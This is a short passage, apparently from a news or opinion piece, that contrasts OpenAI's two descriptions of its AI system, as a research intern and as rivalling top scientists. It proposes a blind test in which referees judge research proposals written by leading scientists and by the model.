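There is much less evidence from fields where researchers have to run experiments or decide which questions are worth asking. In September OpenAI described its system as a research intern that worked under human direction. Eight weeks later its chief executive compared AI with the best scientists in the world. Both descriptions could be accurate if the models are excellent at solving stated problems but much weaker at finding problems to solve. OpenAI could test this by asking leading scientists and its model to propose research projects in each scientist's field, having referees judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and publishing all the results.
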